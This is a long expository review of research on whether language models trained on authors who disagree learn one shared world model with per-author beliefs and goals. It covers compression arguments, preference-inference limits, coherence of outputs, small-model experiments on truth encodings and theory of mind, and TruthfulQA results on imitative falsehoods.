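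The list can be even shorter if the errors follow from one another. Someone who believes the crack exists will probably also believe that the inspectors were careless and that the town needs an evacuation plan. A model that can infer the other errors from the first needs to store only the first.

The same calculation applies to goals, if we replace the 1,000 facts with 1,000 yes/no recommendations.

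| Answers on which the second system differs | Bits for the list of exceptions |
|---|---|
| 50 | 282 |
| 100 | 464 |
| 200 | 717 |
| 500 | 995 |

When two aims lead to opposite advice in half of all cases, listing the exceptions saves almost nothing, since the list takes 995 bits and a second table takes 1,000. Beyond 500 exceptions, the number of bits needed falls again, and a system that reversed every answer would need only a single instruction. The reply to the objection is therefore that beliefs and goals both vary with the author, but people who are wrong about some things agree with everyone else about most things. Cole is wrong about the crack but right about the river, the height of the dam and the price of concrete. This is an assumption of the calculation, and how far it holds for real authors is an empirical question.

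The reply also doesn't show that a predictor would treat the truth as the default. It could just as well store the false system in full, at 1,000 bits, and the truth as that system with 50 exceptions, which also takes 1,282 bits. Either way, the code consists of 950 answers that everybody accepts and 50 that have two settings, and calling one setting the exception is our choice. Adding more truthful authors doesn't help. If most authors are truthful, indicating which system applies takes fewer bits per document, but the two tables take the same space. So with one true and one false system, we can expect a shared core of beliefs, but compression gives no reason to expect the truth about anything in dispute.

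### Scattered and shared errors

Starting from the truth gives a shorter code when authors are wrong in different ways. Suppose there are five false systems besides the truthful one, and each is wrong about 50 facts that all the others get right. If the code starts from the truth, it needs five lists of 50 exceptions, or about 1,410 bits. If it starts from one of the false systems, it needs 282 bits to list the truthful system's exceptions, but each of the other four false systems differs from the starting point on 100 facts, the 50 errors of the first and 50 of its own. Each of those four lists takes 464 bits, for a total of about 2,140 bits.

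Even if no author were right about everything, describing the five false systems as departures from the truth would still take fewer bits (1,410) than describing them as departures from one of the five (about 1,860). At least four of the five are right about any given fact, so a model could assemble a fully correct table from authors who all make mistakes.

A more flexible code could start from a false system, correct its 50 errors, and derive the other four systems from the corrected table. This also takes about 1,410 bits. But the corrected table is the truth, so this code still derives the other four systems from the truth.

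All this depends on the errors being scattered. Suppose instead that the five false systems share 25 errors and each adds 25 of its own. A table that contains the 25 shared errors and is otherwise correct differs from each false system, and from the truth, on 25 facts. If this table is the centre, each of the six systems needs a list of 25 exceptions. Each list takes 165 bits, for a total of 990, compared with 1,410 if the truth is the centre. The shorter code therefore has the shared errors at its centre and encodes the truth as one of six departures from it. The count depends on the number of distinct systems, not on how many authors hold each one, so a large number of truthful encyclopedists would not change it. Errors that people copy from one another, such as the one about knuckles, are the most likely to end up in the centre.

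*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) describes a related code for a corpus in which every mathematics problem appears with both a right and a wrong answer. If the wrong answers are random, the code must record each one separately. If they all follow one false rule that is about as short as the correct one, code length gives no reason to prefer either rule. Krestnikov offers this as motivation, not as an established mechanism, and the paper's experiments with small models support only the rough contrast between random and rule-governed errors.

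These calculations treat every fact as independent, which probably understates the advantage of the truth. A cracked dam should leak, so an author who wrongly believes a dam is cracked has to explain why its inspection tunnels are dry. Some text, such as the log of a water gauge, hardly depends on anyone's opinion. A system of false beliefs must either make exceptions for such text or extend to more and more subjects, and both take extra bits to encode. The truth has less of an advantage over false beliefs with few consequences, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because little else in the corpus conflicts with them.

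### Storage and output

How compactly a model stores an error doesn't affect how often the model should repeat it. If 30% of a newspaper's columnists believe in the crack and the context doesn't yet show who is writing, the model should give "cracked" a probability of 0.3. Once the context shows that the columnist is Cole, that probability should rise to nearly 1. Storing one table with exceptions or two complete worlds in the weights doesn't change either probability.

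The objection is therefore correct about what a base model writes. According to Kalai and colleagues, the optimal base model matches the distribution of its training text. They expect even higher error rates than those they derive for clean data, because real corpora contain "errors and half-truths".

A true answer is also weaker evidence about a model's beliefs than it seems. Krestnikov points out that a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text will favour the truth when errors take several forms. Suppose that a quarter of authors give the right height for a dam, and the rest divide evenly among five wrong heights. The model then gives the right height a probability of 25% and each wrong one 15%. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will be right every time, although three quarters of the authors are wrong and even if nothing in the model marks the right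 height as true. Scattered errors therefore favour the truth in both the shortest code and the ranking of answers, but only the effect on the code is relevant to the world model.

A single table of facts with exceptions for each author differs from two complete worlds when a fact has to carry over from one author to another. If only Adams has mentioned a new turbine, it is not on Cole's list of exceptions, so a model with one table can use it at once when predicting what Cole writes.

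### Mistaken or lying

So far we have assumed that the disagreement about the crack is about facts. But perhaps Cole knows that the dam is sound, wants a free-running river as Brandt does, and has invented the crack to persuade readers. Different combinations of belief and desire then produce the same column. In the theory of Merrill and colleagues, speakers say only what they believe, so a model that followed the theory would treat the lie as sincere.

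More text may settle whether Cole is sincere. If so, Cole's letters will probably urge relatives to move out of the valley, and a predictor that has seen such letters can use them as evidence. But if the corpus contains only the columns, and sincere and lying columnists write the same things, a predictor gains nothing by telling them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R, which scores possible outcomes, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, p(R). The planner includes the person's biases and other failures of rationality, among which they count false beliefs. An observer who knew what the person would do in every possible situation might still be unable to recover p and R, because for any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour. The simplest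 such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that behaviour.

It might seem that we could rule out such planners by preferring the shortest description, as the compression argument does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails. They describe three absurd pairs that are about as short as any pair can be:

- a planner that ignores its reward, together with a reward of zero for everything
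- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward for doing whatever the person does anyway
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with the opposite reward

A short computation gives the behaviour from any correct pair of planner and reward, and another short computation turns the behaviour into any of these three pairs. So none of the three can be much longer than the shortest correct pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the pair we would consider reasonable leaves the behaviour the same and lengthens the description by about one instruction. Describing a Cole who wants the town to be safe and reasons sensibly therefore takes about as many bits as describing a Cole who wants it to flood and always does the opposite of what would cause a flood.

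Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires normative assumptions that observation alone can't supply, such as assumptions about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. On this account, people often agree about one another's motives because they already share such assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind a machine that acts on the preferences it infers, where a wrong inference could do great harm. A text predictor doesn't have to choose among these pairs, since they all predict the same text. But this creates a difficulty for the claim that training unifies beliefs and leaves goals separate, because the claim assumes a boundary between beliefs and goals that the loss does not determine.

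The text may also supply the boundary through people's judgements about each other. For example, one reader accuses Cole of lying, and an editor's correction explains that Cole misread a report. To predict sentences like these, a model has to learn where people draw the line between a mistake and a lie, even if behaviour alone doesn't determine it. A model can also use one planner for many authors, which discourages schemes that treat each author's behaviour as a special case. Sharing a planner doesn't rule out the reversed scheme, though, because one can reverse the shared planner and everyone's aims together.

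### Incoherent answers from coherent opinions

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that next-word prediction makes a model incoherent in both its credences (degrees of belief) and its preferences. If this were true of the world model, a base model's beliefs would be no more unified than its goals. Goldstein grants that the model's token probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning they follow from the probabilities of the propositions the words express, and assumes that the model is uncertain which of several opinions applies. Goldstein treats these opinions as the model's hypotheses, but we can also think of them as different authors' opinions.

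Suppose that the council may repair the dam next year or demolish it, but not both. The numbers below are Goldstein's.

| Opinion | Weight | Repair | Demolish | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

We now give the model three separate questions, and it always outputs its most probable answer. Its answer is 30% for repair and 40% for demolition, because each of those figures has a weight of 0.4 and the alternatives have 0.3 each. Its answer for either one is 30%, because the second and third opinions both give that figure and have a combined weight of 0.6. To be consistent with the first two answers, the third should have been 70%. A bookmaker could profit by trading bets that pay $100 with the model at these prices. The bookmaker would sell it a bet on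 repair for $30 and one on demolition for $40, and buy from it a bet on either for $30. Whatever the council does, the payouts cancel and the model loses $40.

Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that the options are to keep the dam, lower it or remove it, and the model gives these weights to four rankings:

- keep, lower, remove: 0.4
- lower, remove, keep: 0.2
- remove, keep, lower: 0.2
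- remove, lower, keep: 0.2

Keeping then beats lowering, lowering beats removing, and removing beats keeping, each by 0.6 to 0.4. The model would pay a little money for each exchange and end up with the option it started with. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox, in which voters with consistent preferences produce majority preferences that run in a circle. If the model samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, its answers to separate prompts conflict even more often.

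The incoherence arises only at the last step, when the model answers. Each opinion in the table is coherent, and so is their weighted average, because a weighted average of coherent probabilities is always coherent. A model could store the opinions and their weights without contradiction. Its answers clash because each is the one an author would most probably write, and the most probable answers to three questions need not come from the same author.

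Goldstein accepts that the argument is about outputs and that a model's internal states may be coherent, but denies that such states would be beliefs. Beliefs combine with desires to determine which action has the highest expected value, whereas token probabilities determine the next word directly. This is partly an answer to Hofweber and colleagues, who measure a model's credence in a claim by asking the model whether it is true and dividing the probability of assent by the total probability of assent or dissent. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for each of two incompatible claims and 0.8 for the claim that one of them is true, its credences on this measure are coherent, although its most probable answers (no, no and yes) contradict one another. Goldstein may be right that these numbers don't guide action as beliefs do, but a store of facts can help to predict every author without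 guiding action in that way, so the argument does not apply to the world model.

The objection is also weaker on subjects where authors mostly agree. If one opinion has more than half the weight, the most probable answers are sure to agree. Nearly all authors give the same height for the dam, so questions about it should get consistent answers. We should expect incoherence mainly where authors are divided, whether about facts or about what to do.

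It should also be rarer within a single conversation. Once a model has answered 30% for repair and 40% for demolition, both answers are in the context, and 70% is the only continuation that fits them. Goldstein therefore considers whether each conversation might have its own agent even if the underlying model has none. The first answers narrow the mixture of possible authors, and a single author can have consistent beliefs and wishes.

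A model could avoid the problem by becoming certain of one opinion, or by adjusting its answers to complex questions to fit its answers to simple ones. Goldstein replies that either change would make it worse at predicting varied text. This is a good reply for base models but less convincing for assistants, because post-training can reward consistent answers even when they poorly predict what people write.

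## Small models trained from scratch on authors who disagree

The bit counts in the last two sections describe codes that a network could use, but training may produce a different one. To see what networks learn, researchers have invented small worlds, generated text or behaviour for the inhabitants, and trained small models only on that data. The experimenter then knows every fact, every author's errors and every author's aim, and can change one of these without changing the others. Nobody can do this with text from the internet, where an error like Cole's also differs from the truth in how often people write it, in what style, and alongside what other claims. But the experimenter also decides how much the invented authors agree, and much of the dispute is about how much real authors agree.

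### Telling the authors apart

In 2022 Andreas built a very simple world of this kind from propositions such as "cats are mammals" and "elephants are not small". A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, on average a third from each type. Each article listed ten propositions that its single author believed, without the author's type. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary called its hidden state.

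Of the articles the trained network wrote, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type author, so it had not blended the three types into an average author. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new articles.

That may be as good as any reader could do. Suppose the two sets of propositions are equally large and don't overlap, and that the network has read five propositions. If an O-type author picks propositions at random, the chance that all five come from the same set is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, and the author then looks just like an A-type or B-type author. Since O-type authors wrote a third of the articles, even a perfect reader would misjudge 1/48 of all articles, or about 2%.

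Andreas could also choose which type of author the network imitated. When the network started from the average hidden state of A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

The objection requires that a predictor can infer an author's beliefs from context, and this network clearly did. But the experiment could not have revealed a shared world model. Its propositions were true or false only according to the authors, and Andreas did not measure how the network treated anything they all agreed on.

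### Carrying a belief over to another author

In the dam example, a shared world model would let the predictor continue Brandt's column using a fact that only Adams had mentioned. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with arithmetic. They used operators, which are symbols that turn two numbers into a third. Each operator has two meanings, and they chose at random which one to call true. For example, if an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one.

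Each line of the training text names an agent and gives an equation. Truthful agents use an operator's true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents use it at most 20%. The model is a small, four-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

The main test had seven agents, A to G, and four operators. Agents A, B and C used all four operators in the training text, but D, E, F and G used only the first three. On those three, G was truthful, D was untruthful, and E and F were mixed. Joshi and colleagues then checked which meaning of the fourth operator the model would use for D, E, F and G.

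The result depended on which operators A, B and C were truthful about. In one version of the text, A and B were truthful about every operator and C about none, so the truthful agents formed a recognisable group. The model then used the true meaning for G and the false meaning for D, while its answers for E and F varied much more between runs. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about two of the four operators, with little overlap. The true meaning of every operator still appeared in the text, but the model's answers no longer followed a clear pattern. It even favoured the false meaning for G, because the agent most similar to G used the false meaning of the fourth operator.

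A separate test used four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. Joshi and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful from its activations at the equals sign, before it answered. They trained the probes on half of the operators and tested them on the other half. The probes did better when the truthful agents formed a group, regardless of the number of operators.

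The model might infer which kind of agent is writing and then compute one answer, or it might compute both answers and pick one. To find out, Joshi and colleagues trained one probe to read the true answer for the fourth operator from the activations and another to read the false answer. They compared these with control probes trained to read the answer to an unrelated operation.

| Agent | True answer (control) | False answer (control) |
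|---|---|---|
| D, untruthful | 93% (48%) | 96% (25%) |
| E, mixed | 92% (45%) | 95% (25%) |
| F, mixed | 98% (45%) | 91% (25%) |
| G, truthful | 100% (46%) | 79% (24%) |

The percentages show how often each probe correctly predicted the first digit on which the two answers differ. The probes could recover both answers for every agent, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both and then selects one based on the agent.

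This looks much like a single store that holds two versions of each disputed fact. The model learned both meanings of the fourth operator from A, B and C and could use either for D, E, F and G, which is the kind of sharing the compression argument predicts. But neither version was the default. The experimenters had picked the true meanings at random and made both meanings about equally hard to compute, and the untruthful agents were as consistent as the truthful ones. The model therefore extended a group's way of answering to a new member of that group, and so handled truthfulness much as a good predictor would handle one of the eight aims.

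The agents disagree about every operator in this world, so nothing in the experiment is like the dam's height, on which all the columnists agree. Joshi and colleagues point out two more differences from real text. Their model reads the agent's name at the start of each line, whereas a language model usually has to infer who is writing. Also, real authors who are generally truthful still disagree about some things.

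### One bit for truth

The untruthful agents in the arithmetic world share specific wrong answers. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why a network might represent truth even when errors follow no pattern. The explanation starts from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. If this holds, a predictor should assign a higher probability to false statements after one has appeared in a document.

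The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the 71,274 marked events were false. If false events were scattered independently, two events from the same article would both be false in 0.044% of cases, but the actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. This evidence is indirect because the labels record whether an event happened according to the text, so an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place also contributes a "false" event.

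The artificial text consists of sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are right. Otherwise, the generator picks both at random from a list of N attributes.

Suppose the network has memorised every right attribute and is about to predict the last token. If it has worked out from the first pair whether the sequence is true, it loses nothing on a true sequence. On a false one it can only guess, which takes log₂ N bits. The average loss is

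(1 − ρ) log₂ N

If it ignores the first pair, its best prediction gives the right attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the remaining 1 − ρ over the whole list. A true sequence then takes log₂(1/ρ) bits, and a false one takes log₂ N + log₂(1/(1 − ρ)). The average loss is

ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) [log₂ N + log₂(1/(1 − ρ))]

The terms with log₂ N cancel when we subtract the first average from the second, which leaves

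H₂(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

This is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. Tracking the truth of a sequence saves 1 bit when half the sequences are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are. The network gets the full saving only if the list of attributes is long. With a short list, a random attribute is sometimes correct by chance, so the first pair is less reliable evidence of whether the sequence is true.

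In the formula for total description length, the table of correct attributes belongs in the world model W, and the truth bit belongs in z_d, the part for each document's author. A network that represents truth this way has one world model and, for each document, a bit that records whether to rely on that model.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a one-layer transformer can compute this bit. Its attention layer averages contributions from the tokens so far. "France" contributes a vector that points towards "Paris", the attribute the network has memorised for it, and away from "France". "Paris" contributes the opposite vector, so the two cancel after "France Paris". After "France Rome", the contributions leave four components, which point towards "Paris" and "Italy" and away from "France" and "Rome". If each component has length 1, the squared length of the sum is 0 for the true pair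 and 4 for the false one.

Layer normalisation then rescales the network's vector to a fixed length. In "France Paris Japan", little is left of the first pair, so rescaling magnifies the prediction "Tokyo" and the network gives it a high probability. In "France Rome Japan", more is left of the first pair, and it takes up part of the fixed length, so the prediction is weaker and "Paris" gets the same score as "Tokyo". Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear probe at the first attribute can separate true sequences from false ones after this rescaling but not without it. The network has detected only that what it read differs from what it memorised, and in this setup the true attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject.

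When they trained all the weights of a one-layer network on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with ρ at 0.99, the network learned in two phases. It memorised the attributes within the first 1,000 batches. At that point, it gave the second subject's correct attribute a probability of nearly 1 even if the first pair was false. A probe could not separate true sequences from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the network became less confident after a false pair.

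The phases may have come in this order because memorising an attribute saves up to log₂ 512 = 9 bits each time it appears, while the truth bit saves at most 0.08 bits per sequence and is useless until the network has something to compare the text with. The second phase came later when ρ was higher. It still came when only one sequence in a thousand was false, but not when every sequence was true.

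Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers on pairs of English sentences about people and their attributes, with both sentences in a pair true or both false. These models went through the same phases. In Llama-3-8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, they found that the probability of the right word was 4.55 times higher after two true sentences than after two false ones. They do not expect such a model to use exactly the same mechanism as their one-layer network.

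These results favour a single world model with a flag for unreliable authors, at least when falsehoods are random. But knowing that Cole is unreliable about the dam is not enough to predict that Cole will describe a crack. The network must also learn the content of the error, which may then compete with the truth.

### Correct answers against random and consistent errors

Krestnikov compared random and consistent errors in text with no indication of who wrote it. Each of 5,000 mathematics problems appears twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, the correct solution might simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 15, and the wrong one to 2x + 11. The errors are random in one corpus, while in another they form a coherent false system, with one false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

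The obvious test is to check whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one. But scattered errors make this test too easy, because they divide the probability of being wrong among many answers. Krestnikov therefore lists every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, 12 on average, and calculates

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the possible wrong solutions]

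Half of the solutions in the text are correct, so a model that only matches frequencies has a share of 50%, however many forms the errors take. A share above 50% shows that the model favours the correct solution more than its frequency alone would explain.

In models with 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a share of 59.0% against random errors. The share was 59.4% with a second corpus, in which each problem appears with either a correct or a wrong solution. Simpler tests exaggerate this effect. The correct solution had a share of 77.6% against only the wrong solution that appeared in the text, and it won 87.4% of direct comparisons.

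The correct solution had no advantage over the coherent false rules. Its share was 48.8%, and 49.3% when Krestnikov counted only problems whose solutions were equally long. The result was similar for consistent errors in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", for example, and trained models on equal numbers of original and altered paragraphs. The models gave the original a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

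The model prefers whichever system is more common. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when the coherent false rules accounted for 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when they accounted for 80%.

Models below 86 million parameters had shares under 50% even against random errors, and the share fell to 18.6% at 3.5 million. This is partly because very small models give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. On a related set of problems with no errors in the text, where the share should be 100%, the smallest model reached only 64.1%, while the largest reached 99.7%. On the second corpus, the preference for correct solutions appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more.

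#### What the first version claimed

Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from the first version of the paper. One was that models favour the truth at every size, which the low shares of the smallest models do not support. Another was that models slightly prefer coherent false rules because their text is simpler. But the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability.

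The third claim, which matters most for the compression argument, was that a model favours the truth more strongly when the false system takes more bits to describe. One experiment behind it picked one of several false rules at random for each problem. When Krestnikov went from one rule to two, the correct solution won 79% of comparisons instead of 47%. In the first version, Krestnikov took this as a sign that the extra bits needed to specify the rule had weakened the false system. But the correct solution's share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The model had split the same probability between two wrong answers, so each lost more often. With ten rules, the correct solution won 90% of comparisons, although its share had dropped to 38.7%.

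The other experiment used a single false rule that adds a number from a table to the first product in a calculation. The table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries, and larger tables took more bits to store. In the largest models, the correct answer's share, measured only against the wrong answer in the text, rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew. When Krestnikov counted all the wrong answers the table could have produced, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. The apparent rise came from models that had not learned the table and spread their probability over its entries. Neither experiment therefore shows that networks penalise a false system for being long.

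#### Errors that the model can predict

Krestnikov next varied how easily the model could predict which error would appear. In three of the corpora, Krestnikov took the wrong answer from a ten-entry table, choosing the entry differently in each. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, though Krestnikov did not test every method at every size.

| How the corpus picks the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
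|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| From the table, by the last digit of one number in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |
| From the table, by the sum of two last digits | 48.6–49.2% |
| From the table, by the sum of three last digits | 47.6–48.8% |
| By the sum of all the numbers, which no model learned to use | 53.2–56.1% |

The last method is as strict a rule as the others, but the models never learned it, and the correct answer did about as well against it as against random errors. Whether a model can learn to predict an error thus seems to matter more than whether the error follows a rule.

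Even with a share of 43%, the correct answer beat the wrong answer that the table selected, so the result doesn't show that models come to prefer a predictable error to the truth. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share against that one wrong answer was about 65%. These figures imply that the model gave the selected wrong answer roughly a quarter of the probability and divided about a third among other wrong answers. A model that had fully learned the table and matched frequencies would give the correct answer and the selected wrong answer half each. The 43% share may therefore mean only that the model was less sure of the correct answer. The corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally skilled.

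The correct answer did beat one coherent false rule, the one with a single table entry, which always adds the same number to the first product. The correct answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, and differences in length were too small to explain this. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the result, but notes that the rule leaves the rest of the calculation correct. The result would fit the earlier point that a false belief takes more bits if it needs exceptions, since this rule changes only the first multiplication.

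In another test, Krestnikov added steps that check an answer by a different kind of calculation. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution then won 60.5% of comparisons against coherent errors, up from 51.4% without the checks. Krestnikov did not measure the share here, so this gain too may result from split probability.

Since nothing in these problems identifies the author, the experiments show what a model does by default. If the objection is right, a model will have no settled answer when authors are evenly split and the context does not show who is writing. This happened with most of the coherent false rules. Models leaned modestly towards the truth when the errors were unpredictable, as people's independent errors tend to be.

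### Many goals in one world

The authors in all these experiments differ in what they believe but not in what they want. To compare beliefs with goals in a single network, we need agents that want different things and can also be mistaken. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) uses such agents, though its network, ToMnet, predicts movements instead of text. The agents move around gridworlds, which are small grids of squares with walls and coloured objects. ToMnet is given an agent's behaviour in earlier grids and predicts what the agent will do in a new one.

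ToMnet's weights are the same for every agent and hold what Rabinowitz and colleagues call a general theory of mind. From an agent's earlier episodes, the network computes a short list of numbers describing the agent's character. In the harder tasks, it also computes a second list, describing the agent's present state of mind, from the agent's moves so far in the current grid. It then predicts the next move from these lists and the layout of the grid.

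In one experiment, each agent received nearly all its reward from one of four objects, lost a little for every step, and took the best route. Before ToMnet received any data on an agent, its predictions favoured none of the objects, but they did include behaviour common to all the agents, such as moving out of corners, or taking the only object within reach when walls blocked the way to the rest. After a few observations of the agent's past moves, ToMnet predicted a route to the agent's favourite object. Its weights had come to encode the aim of avoiding wasted steps, which all the agents shared, but it had to infer each agent's favourite object from that agent's moves. This matches the division expected from the bit counts between aims that authors share and aims on which they differ.

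Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for moving, and those agents generally went for the closest object. ToMnet could often take this into account after a single earlier episode. If an agent had gone out of its way to reach a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again. If the agent had taken the closest object, ToMnet predicted with less confidence that it would look for the same object next time.

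#### False beliefs from a limited view

For the experiment on false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained agents that could see only a five-by-five window of squares. These agents had to step on a star before collecting their favourite object. When an agent stepped on the star, there was a 10% chance that the objects would swap places. If the swap happened outside its view, the agent made the same next move as if nothing had changed, and it could head back to where it had last seen its favourite.

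ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including the swap, but it correctly predicted that the agent would go to the old place. This is a version of the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which Anne moves Sally's toy while Sally is away and the child has to predict where Sally will look for it. ToMnet somewhat overestimated how much distant swaps affected agents.

The pattern was much the same when training included no swaps, so ToMnet could not have stored the false beliefs as a list of exceptions. It had learned that agents act on what they have seen, so they act on a false belief whenever something changes out of sight. When agents had windows of different sizes, ToMnet inferred from their behaviour how far each one could see.

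This encodes errors more compactly than any method in the previous section, where each mistaken group needed its own list of exceptions. A predictor that has learned how beliefs arise can use its model of the world to infer many of an agent's errors from only what the agent has been able to observe.

It also suggests a difference between beliefs and goals that does not depend on how much people agree. An agent's belief about where its favourite object is follows from the state of the world and what the agent has seen, but nothing in the grid determines which object is its favourite. This is close to the contrast in Andreas's working definitions of belief and desire.

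The setup makes this easier than it would be with text. ToMnet receives the true state of the grid as input, whereas a language model has to infer the state of the world from what authors write, including authors who are wrong. The agents' mistakes also come from what they could not see. People make such mistakes too, but they copy many of their errors from one another, and Cole's field of view may not explain the crack. *Machine Theory of Mind* does not test ToMnet when its own view of the grid is limited.

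*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes ToMnet+, a later network that builds on ToMnet. ToMnet+ infers social relationships from how agents interact and predicts with over 80% accuracy where an agent wants to go. The review also notes that ToMnet needs a lot of training data.

#### Goals without a separate place for them

ToMnet has a separate built-in component for representing each agent's character, which may partly explain why it kept goals apart from general knowledge. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, used ordinary sequence models without such a component. They trained a transformer from scratch to predict the moves of agents that visit coloured locations in a gridworld in a certain order, and another kind of sequence model on a simulated four-legged robot with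 similar tasks. The training data recorded what the agents observed and did, but not their goals or rewards.

In the gridworld model, a linear probe could decode an agent's current goal from the activations, more reliably as the agent revealed more of its route. Kobayashi and colleagues then used further examples with labelled goals to learn a small adjustment to the activations for each goal, without changing the model's weights. By applying these adjustments one after another, they could direct both models through longer series of goals, in orders that did not occur in training, with a high success rate.

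So the models had learned movement skills that could serve many goals, much like the single planner that takes an aim as its input. The adjustments worked best near the middle of each model, although in the gridworld model a probe could detect the goal up to the last layer. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the layers between the middle and the end turn a goal that lasts for many steps into individual moves.

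## What large models answer and choose

Most of the evidence on large models comes from asking them questions, because nobody has a list of what each person who wrote the training text believed or wanted. An answer doesn't show whether the model stores a claim as true or only attributes it to the sort of person who would be answering. Most of the models researchers have questioned are assistants, whose consistent answers may come from post-training.

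### Popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA, which introduced the term "imitative falsehoods", tests whether models repeat common false beliefs. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. They selected 437 by testing questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently got right, then used this experience to write another 380 without testing them. The best model in 2021, the same GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

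An answer counted as truthful if it contained nothing false, so "No comment" passed. Only 21% of that model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Changing the prompt significantly affected how often GPT-3 was truthful, but not how often it was both truthful and informative. Encouragement in the prompt seems to have increased the number of evasive answers but not the number of correct ones. This is some evidence against the idea that the model had stored the truth and needed only a context with a truthful author.

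Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Vague answers like the first may have raised the small models' scores, but the trend also appeared when models had to choose among supplied answers. No model did significantly better than guessing on that version.

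Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models may repeat more misconceptions because they have learned the training text better. They also considered that the questions might exploit some other weakness of large models, such as difficulty with unusual wording, since many had been selected to be hard for GPT-3. To test this, they changed one to three words in each question, which kept its form but turned it into ordinary trivia. If the form were the problem, large models should have failed these questions too, but truthfulness improved with size in every family. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Larger GPT-Neo/J models were also less truthful on the original questions, although none had been selected to be hard for them. These results favour imitation of the training text, but they can't exclude a weakness related to the questions' meaning.

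The trend did not hold for later models. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared scores on TruthfulQA with scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, for 63 base models from 16 families. In the Pythia family, whose eight models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, one score fell as the other rose, with a correlation of −0.989. Among models above 7 billion parameters in the Llama, Falcon and OPT families, the two scores rose together. Amin puts the turning point at 0.12 billion parameters for OPT and 7 billion for Falcon, and found no decline at any tested size for Phi and Qwen3, which had more carefully selected training text. Some of these estimates are rough. Pythia's turning point is estimated at 3.5 billion parameters, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends beyond the largest model in the family.

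Post-training also seems to help. Lin and colleagues noted that several newer systems, including the post-trained InstructGPT, improved on their original results but still scored far below humans. Amin reports a correlation of 0.72 between reasoning and truthfulness among 34 frontier models from ten laboratories.

The reason the trend reversed is less clear. Amin attributes part of the change to the selection of training text, but acknowledges that comparing two generations of Qwen models doesn't isolate text selection from other changes in training. TruthfulQA has also been public since 2021, so newer corpora may contain its questions and answers. We would expect a higher score if large models store the truth and treat misconceptions as exceptions that apply to some authors. But we would also expect one from a model that matches frequencies, if more people now debunk the superstition about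 mirrors than repeat it.

### What is true and what sounds true

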